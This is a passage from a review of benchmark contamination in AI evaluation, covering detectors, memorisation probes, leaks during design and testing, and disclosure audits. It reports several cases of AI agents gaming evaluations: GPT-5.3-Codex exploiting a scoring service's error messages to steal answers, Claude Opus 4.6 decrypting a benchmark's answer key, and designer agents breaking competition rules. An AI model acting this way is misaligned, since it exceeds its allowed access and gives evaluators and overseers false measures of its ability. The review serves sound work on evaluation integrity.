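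The suspect and comparison questions must differ only in whether the model could have seen them in training. If the suspect questions come from 2021 and the others from 2026, the test may report changes in topic and style as memorisation. This false alarm is common enough to have misled researchers about how well the method works. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2025) found that membership tests based on three common assumptions could do no better than guessing on real pretraining data.

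Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three methods for whole datasets on 25 models. Only 201 of 335 results (60%) were correct. The easiest trial used Pythia, a family of models whose training data is public, and 32 combinations of model and text collection, half of which had been in training:

| Method | Source of comparison | Correct |
|---|---|---|
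| LLM Dataset Inference | Real texts that the model hasn't seen | 28 of 32 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | Texts that another model writes in the same style | 12 of 32 |
| CoDeC | The same text with and without another example from its dataset | 16 of 32 |

CoDeC checks whether giving a model an example makes similar text easier to predict, which it usually does unless the model already knows the dataset. It flagged all 32 cases and was right about half of them, so it couldn't tell the texts used in training from others in the same collection. LLM Dataset Inference did well on the same cases, but it gave false alarms on real benchmarks whose training and test questions differed in style.

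A negative result may only mean that the auditors tested too few items. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula for the smallest contaminated share that a test will detect 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm:

smallest detectable share ≈ 2.486 / (*e* × √*m*)

Here *m* is the number of items, and *e* is the difference between the average test scores of seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation for unseen items. With *e* = 0.5, an audit of 500 tasks can detect contamination of about 22% or more. With the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, the minimum detectable contamination is 53%, and an audit would have about an even chance of missing a benchmark that was one-third contaminated.

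These figures are approximate and assume a large supply of clean texts for comparison. When Shihab and colleagues ran audits of the size the formula prescribes, the formula proved inaccurate in all nine cases that had passed their checks. They recommend simulating the actual test instead. They also recommend training a classifier to separate the seen and unseen texts without using the model under audit. If the classifier succeeds, the texts themselves differ and the comparison is unsound.

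### How reliable the detectors are

*Are LLM Benchmarks Already Contaminated?* (Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 55 studies, found no detector that was dependable in all the conditions that matter, as Landgrebe and Smith report in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). The review covered different types of contamination, levels of access and stages of training.

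Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, are especially hard to test. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on half the questions from six benchmarks, with worked solutions. Its average score was 8.8 points higher than with clean training. They then applied ten detectors and measured how often each gave a seen question a higher score than an unseen one, where guessing would give 50%. The best detector did so 89% of the time, and several others about 73%.

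Next, they gave the contaminated model a short period of reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, on clean questions. Most of the detectors became less accurate, and even less accurate with more of it. But the contaminated model still scored 45.6%, compared with 40.5% for a model trained only on clean data. Wang and colleagues attribute the detectors' loss of accuracy to a feature of the learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the model. Many similar algorithms share this feature.

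In another experiment, models that could already reason well were contaminated as the last step of training. Nearly all the detectors then performed close to chance. The models had also become more confident on similar unseen questions, so the difference in confidence that the detectors rely on had largely disappeared.

Combining detectors may help, but the evidence conflicts. *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs* (Gallus, 2025) found that no technique reliably identified maths problems that had entered pretraining by accident, and that combining techniques added little. Gallus suggests that accidental exposure leaves fainter traces than the deliberate fine-tuning used in many experiments. *Controllable Contamination Detection for Reliable LLM Evaluation with Statistical Guarantees* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined several detectors while limiting the share of false alarms, and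 removed more contamination from benchmarks than earlier methods did. Both findings may be right, since a filter can remove many contaminated items and still misjudge many others.

A strong positive result, such as Gemini reproducing a repair from an ID, is therefore much more informative than a negative one. Ulurmak and Kurban advise auditors to report "no contamination detected" as a result that applies only to the method and level of access used, never as proof that the training data is clean.

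### How much exposure changes a score

Even a perfect detector wouldn't show how many points a model gained from contamination. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measures this gain by controlling exposure. The experiment uses 2,048 new programming tasks, each with a code name and four possible values to insert into a program. Only one value passes all the hidden tests, and nothing in the task reveals which, so a model that hasn't seen the answer can only guess.

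Singh split the tasks in half and, for each combination of model and programming language, trained one adapter (a small set of extra weights) on the answers to each half. Every task therefore has one score from an adapter trained on its answer and one from an adapter that wasn't, so differences in task difficulty cancel out.

| Model and language | Not exposed | Exposed | Effect in points | Effect after paraphrasing |
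|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | +3.22 | +3.21 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | +7.20 | +7.50 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | +10.66 | +10.31 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | +4.26 | +4.09 |

All of these effects are statistically significant. Renaming the tables or data fields as well as rewording the task reduced the average effect from 6.3 to 4.0 points. A rewording test would have missed nearly all of the contamination in the paraphrased tasks, because the score hardly fell. However, every version kept the same code name, which gave the model a fixed cue for the answer. Rewording may work better on ordinary questions without such a cue.

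These effects cannot simply be subtracted from another model's score, because each training record appeared 32 times, unlike in chance exposure on the web, and the size of the effect depends on settings such as adapter strength. But the experiment shows that exposure alone can raise a score by several points, and that the amount varies with the model and the task.

### Probing a designer and an executor

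OpenAI's method can be extended to a system with two models by questioning each one separately, since a clean executor says nothing about what the designer remembers. An audit could proceed as follows:

1. Question the designer about the held-out tasks in sessions whose records it can't open later. Otherwise, a designer that reads files could find the answers that the questioner used. Also ask it to write a harness from the benchmark's name alone. Details of particular test tasks in that harness would have to come from training.
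2. Question the executor by itself and again inside the finished harness, because a new design can help it recall answers that it previously missed.
3. Ask both models about tasks published after their training cutoffs. Any apparent recall there is a false alarm and shows how common false alarms are.
4. Label a task as suspect if either model recalls it. Take the clean tasks from those published after both cutoffs, since failing to recite a task doesn't prove that a model never saw it.
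5. Run the starting and revised harnesses on both groups with the same executor, and compare the gains:

extra gain = gain on suspect tasks − gain on clean tasks

In the earlier example, the executor had memorised 20 of 100 answers. Retries raised its score by 40 points on those 20 tasks and did not change it on the other 80. The extra gain is therefore 40 points, although the overall score rose by only 8.

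Real results would be less clear. If only 12 held-out tasks are suspect, each is worth more than 8 points of that group's score, so the experimenters would need repeated runs and preferably more tasks. Scores on the suspect tasks may also be easier to improve for reasons unrelated to memorisation. For example, older tasks might fail more often because the starting harness lacks a tool that the new one supplies. Choosing clean tasks of the same type, with similar scores under the starting harness, reduces this problem.

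An extra gain on suspect tasks could come from what either model remembers. To find out which, experimenters can repeat the search with the same executor and a designer whose training cutoff precedes the benchmark. An older designer will probably produce smaller gains on all tasks, so the relevant measure is the difference in gain between suspect and clean tasks. If that difference disappears, it probably came from the original designer's knowledge. If it remains, the executor probably remembers the tasks, which experimenters can test by running both harnesses with an older executor.

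Faulty tasks can help reveal memorisation. When hidden tests require a name that the description never gives, as with `get_annotation`, a model will seldom pass without outside knowledge. Experimenters can score such tasks separately. If a revised harness starts passing them, they should search it for the missing names. Finding a name there would suggest that the designer supplied it, while an executor that produces the name without help from the harness has probably remembered it.

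## Cases where answers leaked during design or testing

Answers can also reach a system after training, while a designer is working on it or during the test itself. Probing a model can show what it learned in training, but the evidence of these later leaks is in the records of the runs. Several research teams have published what they found in such records.

### A designer that collected the answers

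In *The Meta-Agent Challenge*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 or 24 hours to build an agent that would face a hidden test. The coding agents were the designers, and a separate executor model ran what they built, either Qwen3-8B (for mathematics, science and programming contests) or Claude Haiku 4.5 (for bug fixing and command-line work). A designer could submit a draft at any time and learn which development tasks the draft had solved. The answers stayed in a separate part of the system that the designer couldn't open.

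While working on the science tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex exploited a flaw in the scoring service's error reports and collected all 591 development questions with their answers. Nobody had told it to look for weaknesses. An auditing agent that reads the records of each run and the finished code found the attack.

The stolen answers gave no advantage in the final test because they came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, while the hidden test used 198 questions from GPQA Diamond, a different science benchmark. The designer also could not score drafts on the test questions during development. Lu and colleagues conclude that the failed attack validates held-out evaluation. The result supports this for copied answers, but a test drawn from the same exam could have contained near-copies of the stolen questions.

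The auditor flagged five of the 117 trials in the published results for various kinds of cheating. None had an inflated test score, so Lu and colleagues kept all five in their averages. Some flagged trials scored much lower than the same designer's other attempts. In mathematics, GPT-5.3-Codex's flagged trial scored 1.7%, while its other two scored 25.0% and 38.3%. Cheating may have taken time away from design work, or designers may have been more likely to cheat when their agents were failing.

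### Scores that leaked into a study of workflows

A leak can also distort conclusions about which designs work. In *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows*, Cadet, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 28,568 workflows that AFlow's search had produced for 26 kinds of puzzle. They had a language model propose features that might predict a workflow's score, such as prompt length. In early runs, the model proposed two features that predicted scores without describing the design.

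One feature was the search round number. Because AFlow builds on high-scoring workflows, a workflow from round 18 will probably beat one from round 3 whatever it contains. The other feature was the average training score for each puzzle and difficulty level. It made the predictions look very accurate, but mostly by revealing how hard each puzzle was. Cadet and colleagues call the resulting fit "spuriously high", which may be how they noticed the problem. They don't say how they noticed the problem with the round number.

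Cadet and colleagues removed the round number from the data the model could read, so the model could not use it. For the average scores, they only added an instruction not to use them. They made both changes before the final analysis. They also checked their conclusions on held-out searches, keeping all the workflows from one search on the same side of the split, so these two leaks are unlikely to have affected the published findings.

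### Test examples in an official prompt

People can leak answers without a designer model. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks, including TAU-bench Airline, in which an agent handles customers' flight reservations. That benchmark's official code included a "few-shot" agent, whose prompt contains worked examples. Some of these examples came from the benchmark itself, so every executor that used this harness had test material in its prompt.

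Kapoor and colleagues found the leak only after paying for the runs, when they reviewed the agents' logs with software that uses language models. They dropped the few-shot agent's results, and the size of the leak's effect on its scores remains unknown. The cause resembles Canedo's accidental inclusion of success criteria in a prompt, but here the faulty harness came with the benchmark, so other researchers could use it too.

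### Leaked answers on BrowseComp

Other leaks happen when an agent finds the answer during the test, which Angulo and colleagues call acquired contamination. Kapoor and colleagues recorded eight cases on AssistantBench, a set of web-research tasks, in which agents found the correct answers in a public copy of the dataset or in a research paper.

BrowseComp is especially exposed to leaked answers because it tests how well agents search the web, so evaluators can't simply cut off web access. The OECD incident record *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (March 2026) describes how the model inferred that it was being tested, identified the benchmark and decrypted its answers.

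The effect on the overall score was small. Anthropic improved its detection software and corrected the results in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report it publishes on a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic made similar corrections for Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Model and setup | Questions flagged | Original score | Corrected score | Still correct when rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, one agent | 3 more | 83.97% | 83.73% | Not rerun |
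| Opus 4.6, several agents | 11 | 86.81% | 86.57% | 8 of 11 |
| Sonnet 4.6, one agent | 9 more | 74.72% | 74.01% | Not rerun |
| Sonnet 4.6, several agents | 11 | 82.62% | 82.07% | 5 of 11 |

For single agents, Anthropic counted the newly flagged answers as wrong. This probably overcorrects, because an agent might have solved some of those questions without the leaked answers. For groups of agents, Anthropic blocked the leaking pages and reran the questions, which is fairer. The agents then got 13 of the 22 questions right (59%), well below their usual rate of more than 80%. The leaks may have occurred mostly on hard questions, perhaps because agents search longer when they are stuck.

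Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent setup for each model, so its other single-agent results may still include leaked answers.

### Search-time contamination in research agents

Researchers also use the term search-time contamination for answers that an agent finds through web search. Han and colleagues described it in 2025 and detected it by checking whether an agent's searches led to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmark datasets. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, point out that such a visit doesn't prove that the agent found an answer, and that answers also appear on forums and exam-preparation sites. They separate three levels of exposure:

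- The search results include a page associated with a benchmark.
- The agent opens a page that contains the question or its source, but not the answer.
- The agent opens a page that contains both the question and the answer.

Tongyi Deep Research, an open model trained for long web searches, was tested on six sets of medical questions. The third column of the table below gives the share of questions for which the agent opened a page containing the answer.

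| Benchmark | Questions | Answer found | Score without search | Score with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical subset | 149 | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 28.5% | 40.6% |

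Leaked answers can't explain most of the benefit of searching. On MedXpertQA, search raised the score by 12 points, but the agent found leaked answers to fewer than 1% of the questions.

Wang and colleagues estimate the inflation at up to 4% on Humanity's Last Exam, which seems too high for copied answers alone. The agent opened a page with the answer for only three of the 149 questions, so copying can have added at most 2 points. The 4% figure matches the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 for which no benchmark-related page turned up (20.8%), but those 77 questions may have been harder. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the agent scored higher on the questions without such pages than on the full set.

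MedMCQA gives a better estimate of the leaks' effect because the agent found many more answers there. It got 95% of the leaked questions right and 85% of the others. If it would have done equally well on both groups without the leaks, they added about 2.5 points to its overall score. The effect could be larger if the leaked questions were harder.

The order of events suggests that agents use the answers they find. At any given step, an agent that had already opened a page with the answer was 2.2 to 8.9 times as likely to reach the correct answer as one that hadn't, depending on the benchmark. On MedMCQA, the share of correct predictions rose from 19% just before agents opened such a page to 79% just after. That jump exaggerates the effect, because Wang and colleagues counted a step as wrong if the agent had not yet given an answer. Finding a benchmark-related page without the answer did not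 consistently help.

Frequent exposure to leaked answers does not always raise a score much. Gemini Deep Research, a commercial system, visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without. The model could evidently answer most of the questions already, and it may have learned some of the answers from the benchmark during training.

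### Instructions compared with isolation

Evaluators can tell a model not to use forbidden data or block its access to the data. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) tested what happens when a model tries to cheat. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote programs to improve a classifier, a statistical model that sorts data into categories. Some prompts gave ordinary instructions, while others rewarded only a high validation score and told the model to load any validation data it could find. Both kinds gave the exact location of the validation file.

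Each program ran twice, once with the file in place and once inside a sandbox where the file didn't exist. Monitoring software recorded every time the program or any helper program opened the file. The experiment used two datasets, with 50 programs for each combination of dataset and prompt. One of the cheating programs had an error and couldn't run. The other 99 all opened the file when it was there, and none did in the sandbox.

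This is strong evidence for isolation but weaker evidence on whether instructions fail, because the cheating prompt asked for the forbidden behaviour and the model followed it. With the ordinary prompt, none of the 100 programs tried to open the file. The true rate could still be as high as about 3%, which could produce several leaks in a search that tries hundreds of designs.

The Meta-Agent Challenge is better evidence that warnings can fail. Its instructions for the mathematics tasks warned of disqualification for using unauthorised models or obtaining the test questions online, and mentioned network monitoring. The auditor still flagged a mathematics trial for cheating.

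Isolation protects information only if the model can't get it elsewhere. One of Sargsyan's datasets comes with a widely used programming library, so a program could have loaded the data without opening the protected file. No program did, perhaps because the prompt had given them an easier route. Restricting a research agent to a trusted collection has the same weakness. Valyu Deep Research, which seems to search curated sources such as medical journals, found no leaked answers for 100 MedQA questions, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, a benchmark whose questions come from journal articles.

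A design loop is also harder to isolate than a single program because the designer needs feedback. In the Meta-Agent Challenge, the designer couldn't open the files with the answers, but it could receive error reports from the service that held them. Experimenters can reduce the risk of leaking answers this way by returning only scores and a short, fixed list of error codes. The designer needs no feedback from the final test, so experimenters can cut it off completely at that stage.

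### Why evaluators read transcripts

A correct answer earns the same score whether an agent worked it out or copied it. Searching the training data or asking the model what it remembers won't reveal a leak if the agent first saw the answer during the test. That kind of leak is usually visible only in the transcript, which records the agent's searches, files and tool calls.

Evaluators of a two-model system need the designer's transcripts as well as the executor's. GPT-5.3-Codex collected the development answers before the final test began, so a reviewer who read only the executor's test transcripts would probably have found nothing wrong.

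Transcripts can be very long, so evaluators usually search them automatically first. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build and improve AI agents, scans everything an agent can read for signs of leaked test material. The scan is deliberately oversensitive. It raised 348 alerts over seven tasks, and a person who read each one in context found no real leaks. For example, many agents had used the phrase "ground truth" for test cases they had invented themselves.

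Automatic checks also miss leaks. Anthropic's original software missed at least 12 cases in the single-agent runs in the table above. Wang and colleagues used DeepSeek V4 Pro to judge whether a page revealed the answer, and compared its judgments with human ones on Medbullets. Everything it flagged was a real leak, but it found only 83% of the leaks people had identified.

Lu and colleagues tested their auditor, Claude Opus 4.6, by giving designers a task without the credentials needed to call the executor. Designers broke the rules in seven of eight trials, and the auditor agreed with a human reviewer on all eight. This sample is too small to establish high accuracy, since the true agreement rate could be as low as about 63%. Only one trial was clean, so there is almost no evidence about how often the auditor raises false alarms.

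Publishing transcripts lets outsiders find mistakes that the original team missed. After Kapoor and colleagues removed the few-shot agent, their leaderboard still had results for a general-purpose agent on TAU-bench. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) showed from the published records, without running any agents, that the scoring program had graded only about half of that agent's conversations and counted the rest as failures. This was a scoring fault, not a leak, and it lowered the agent's score. The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed the fault and added a disclosure within five weeks.

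### What the cases can't show about frequency

The published cases come from teams that kept records, searched them and chose to report what they found, so these cases can't show how many leaks went unnoticed. Outsiders often can't check for leaks themselves. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that carry out research tasks and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released execution traces or the random seeds needed to repeat a run.

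Systematically measured leak rates vary widely with the benchmark, the agent and the definition of a leak. The same agent found answers for 0.9% of questions on one medical benchmark and 24.3% on another. On the same 100 MedQA questions, the rate was 60% for Gemini Deep Research, 9% for Step Deep Research and zero for Valyu. On MedMCQA, 24% of questions are affected if a leak means opening a page with the answer, but 74% are if it includes any benchmark-related page in the search results.

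The Meta-Agent Challenge flagged five of 117 trials. That rate reflects one auditor's judgment of particular models under strong pressure to raise a score, so it isn't a general estimate of how often designers cheat. A general estimate would require a random sample of runs from many kinds of system and a single definition of a leak.

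## What published evaluations disclose

Most readers of a benchmark score never see the transcripts or training data behind it, so they depend on what the evaluators report. Two audits in 2026 measured how much evaluators disclose. Neither was specific to systems with a separate designer, so their results reflect general reporting habits.

### Twelve benchmark papers

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, scored the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four static ones, in which a model just answers questions. They wanted to know whether a reader with only the paper and its public code could work out what the researchers had run. One auditor scored each paper on up to five fields, giving 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none, then averaged the scores.

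| Field | Main requirements | Agent papers | Static papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, subset and scoring program | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | Prompts, tools, stopping rule and software environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Inference settings | Sampling method and attempts per task | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, money or time | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures | Counts for each kind of failure | 0.31 | 0.62 |
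| Average | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the agent papers reported what its runs cost, so a reader can't tell whether a design is better or just makes ten times as many model calls. None fully specified its harness either. The main omission was a digest, which is a fingerprint computed from the contents of the software environment. Some papers gave a name tag instead, but a tag can later point to different software.

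In Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi's scores, the gap between the agent and static papers' averages comes from fields other than the harness field. Removing that field lowers the agent average slightly, to 0.36. This contradicts their suggestion that the field, which the static papers don't have, pulls the agent average down.

The paper estimates that a second auditor might change two or three scores. Three changes of half a point would move the agent average by less than 0.04, so having only one auditor matters less than the choice of papers. All eight agent papers date from 2023 or 2024. For two of them, the auditor couldn't load the full text and relied on the abstract and code repository, so some details scored as missing may be in the papers.

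The audit also has no field for contamination, which Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi treat as a separate problem. A paper could score 1.0 even if its executor had memorised every answer.

### Forty-one documents and five types of contamination

Angulo and colleagues included contamination in their review of 41 documents: 12 system cards, 20 benchmark papers and 9 reports by outside evaluators. Two coders who had no part in designing the study read each document and assessed only the first capability score it reported, even if it described a later one better. They looked for controls on each of the five types of contamination and for three other items. One of these was the elicitation budget, which covers the harness, the number of attempts and other efforts to get the best performance from a model.

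After exclusions, 38 documents remained:

| Item | Fully reported | At least mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores for groups of tasks | 39% | 58% |
| Elicitation budget | 13% | 92% |
| Direct contamination | 5% | 21% |
| Derivative contamination | 0% | 11% |
| Temporal contamination | 8% | 16% |
| Distributional contamination | 8% | 11% |
| Acquired contamination | 5% | 38% |
| Whether others can regenerate the questions | 11% | 50% |

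The figures for acquired contamination cover only the 21 documents in which the model could access something outside its own weights. No document fully addressed all five types. None of the system cards fully reported any of the eight items, perhaps because a system card has to cover dozens of evaluations in limited space.

The coders often disagreed. On the 29 documents they coded after a practice round, they gave the same answer 65% of the time. Angulo and colleagues measured agreement with a form of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. The basic formula is:

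kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The eight items had kappas between 0.00 and 0.35. When one coder coded five documents twice, the two sets of answers had a kappa of 0.84.

Kappa can be low simply because an answer is rare. If two coders each record "absent" for 90% of documents at random, they will agree on 82% by chance, which leaves little room to improve on chance. On derivative contamination, the coders agreed on 79% of documents and kappa was still zero. Angulo and colleagues therefore used a second measure that is less affected by rare answers. Six items passed the threshold they had set in advance, but the items on acquired contamination and on separate scores for groups of tasks did not.

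The coders' disagreement doesn't change the finding that no document fully addressed all five types. Neither coder found full disclosure of derivative contamination in any document they both read, so settling their disputes differently couldn't have made any of those documents count as complete.

The 13% figure for elicitation budgets is less certain because it depends on what counts as identifying a harness. The two coders disagreed about whether the description was sufficient in eleven documents, and one of the paper's authors marked all eleven as partial. Counting them as complete would raise the rate to 42%. Either way, most documents mention elicitation without giving enough detail.

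The audit gives no usable rate for acquired contamination, the type of leak most relevant to agents. The 5% figure reflects a single document, and the rate could be from 0 to 45% depending on which coder's answers are used. In ten of the 18 remaining disputes, the coders disagreed about whether the question applied.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a much larger automated survey of more than 100,000 results from 5,816 models, found similar gaps. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the run, such as the sampling temperature, was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. The true figure may be lower, because software can miss details in a paper's text. For 98.2% of the pairings of model and benchmark, the scores came from only one party, so most scores have no independent comparison.

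### The case for an audit trail

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Ganhotra argues that companies use coding scores to choose tools, but a score alone gives them no way to respond when a benchmark turns out to be faulty. When OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified and then for SWE-bench Pro, it published its findings but not its labels for individual tasks, so outsiders can't remove the faulty tasks and recalculate old scores.

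Ganhotra wants each score to come with a record of:

- how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed
- any details that the tests require but the tasks don't state
- what the evaluators did to limit leaks
- how uncertain the score is
- a second score on any cleaner part of the benchmark.

He would apply the same standard to companies' private benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal test called Expert-SWE but did not disclose the test's contents or how anyone had vetted it.

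Outsiders can't easily reconstruct such a record later. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, examined nine benchmark setups from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They checked whether answers could have leaked through training data, retrieval during the test or the harness, and treated missing evidence as unknown instead of clean. They couldn't rule out any of the three possible leaks in each setup, 27 in all, though they confirmed leaks in only four setups. Before discussing their answers, their two coders agreed on only four of the nine setups when judging whether and how a leak had occurred.

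Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 for contamination by giving it bug reports and asking which files needed changing. It scored 10 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than on similar bugs from the same projects, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −3 to 23 points, so the test didn't establish whether the model had seen the benchmark in training.

Ganhotra's list mostly describes the benchmark. A system with a separate designer also needs a record of the search, including how many designs the experimenters tried, which only they can report. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) cites the case of a developer that privately tested 27 variants of a model. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) shows how to calculate whether hidden selection could explain a published lead, but not how to tell whether it occurred.

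### Costs and objections

*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman et al., 2025) proposes that developers publish either their training data or statistics on how much of each test appears in it. As of September 2024, nine of 30 developers had done one or the other. Publishing only statistics lets developers keep their data secret, but readers have to trust the figures. OpenAI, one of the nine, had said that GPT-4's results on Codeforces programming problems were free of contamination. Outsiders then found that the model solved all ten older problems they tried and none of the newer ones.

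*Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a way to rely less on trust. A developer sends a record of the training run to a public website, which verifies it and compares hashes of the training data (short codes computed from each piece) with hashes of known texts. An ordinary hash changes completely if one character changes, so this would catch exact copies of a test but not paraphrases.

Publishing transcripts can also spoil a private test, because they contain the questions and future models can train on them. If the test stays secret, readers must take one organisation's word that it is sound, unless a trusted third party can inspect it. Even without publication, running a private test on a closed model sends the questions to the model's developer. Angulo and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers exposed 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets by testing closed models through web interfaces.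 One compromise is to publish summary counts immediately and the transcripts after the test is retired.

Disclosure also takes work, and Reuel and colleagues note that researchers have rarely adopted forms they must fill in by hand. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest having the harness write the record automatically, and their additions to two open harnesses take about 30 lines each. Some checks can be reported in a few sentences. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) describes a medical agent and compares its 200 test cases with all 8,178 texts the agent could retrieve. No case shared more than 1.5% of its eight-word runs with any of them. The paper also states that the final rounds of tuning used a separate set of 539 cases. These disclosures don't cover the underlying model's training data.

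Disclosures can be false, and Angulo and colleagues warn that filling in the disclosure form could become a ritual. Readers may also ignore what is disclosed. All eight computer scientists interviewed in *The Trust Paradox* (2026) distrusted leaderboards but still used them.

These are good reasons not to treat a disclosure as proof, but weaker reasons for omitting details of a design search. The experimenters know how many designs they tried, what the designer model read and how they divided the tasks, and they can publish all of this without revealing training data or test questions.

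### An example report

Angulo and colleagues allow "unknown" as an answer but ask for one of three reasons: nobody making the report could verify it, nobody checked, or someone knows but won't say. They let evaluators call acquired contamination controlled only if they cut off the network, read transcripts, and monitored the sandbox's boundary. The paper's own sample record breaks this rule because it claims control without boundary monitoring.

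The report below follows those conventions for an invented system, using the benchmark of 100 maths questions from earlier.

| Entry | Report |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | Version 1.0, public since June 2025 |
| Designer | Model A, fixed version. Its developer gives a cutoff of September 2025, so it may have trained on every question |
| Executor | Model B, fixed version. Cutoff unknown (unverifiable: its developer publishes none) |
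| Original training data | Unknown for both models (the developers withhold it) |
| Further training | None |
| Source of each search and validation question | 31 adapted from past competitions and 9 written for the benchmark. An attached file lists the source of each |
| Split | 20 search, 20 validation and 60 held-out questions, with near-copies in the same set |
| Designs tried | 28, including 8 from a search that the experimenters abandoned after a software fault. They ran 5 on the validation set and 1 on the held-out set |
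| Feedback to the designer | Questions, answers, scores and transcripts from the search set. Nothing from the other sets |
| Computation | 10 model calls per held-out question for both designs |
| Held-out score, Model B | Starting design 33 of 60 (55%), new design 39 of 60 (65%). Gain: 10 points, 95% interval −1 to 21 |
| Held-out score with a different executor, Model C (cutoff March 2025) | Starting design 26 of 60 (43%), new design 27 of 60 (45%). Gain: 2 points, 95% interval −8 to 11 |
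| Memorisation audit | Model A completed hidden text from 7 held-out questions and from none of 60 new ones. Model B completed none |
| Model B's score without those 7 questions | Starting design 30 of 53 (57%), new design 34 of 53 (64%) |
| Audit of the design | A search for wording and answers from the held-out questions found no matches. One person read the whole design |
| Audit of the runs | Network closed except for model calls during both design and testing. A log kept outside the sandbox shows no other traffic. Software flagged 4 transcripts, and a person who read them found no leaks |
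| Direct contamination | Not controlled: the questions are public |
| Derivative contamination | Not controlled: most questions come from public competitions |
| Temporal contamination | Not applicable: the answers don't depend on later events |
| Distributional contamination | Unknown (not assessed: nobody tested altered questions) |
| Acquired contamination | Controlled, by the measures listed under the audit of the runs |

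The intervals come from comparing the two designs question by question. With Model B, the new design solved nine questions that the starting design missed, and the starting design solved three that the new one missed. The net gain of six could be due to chance. With Model C, the net gain was one question, so there is little evidence that the new design helps other executors.

The reasons given for "unknown" show that only Model B's developer can provide its cutoff, but the experimenters could test for distributional contamination themselves.
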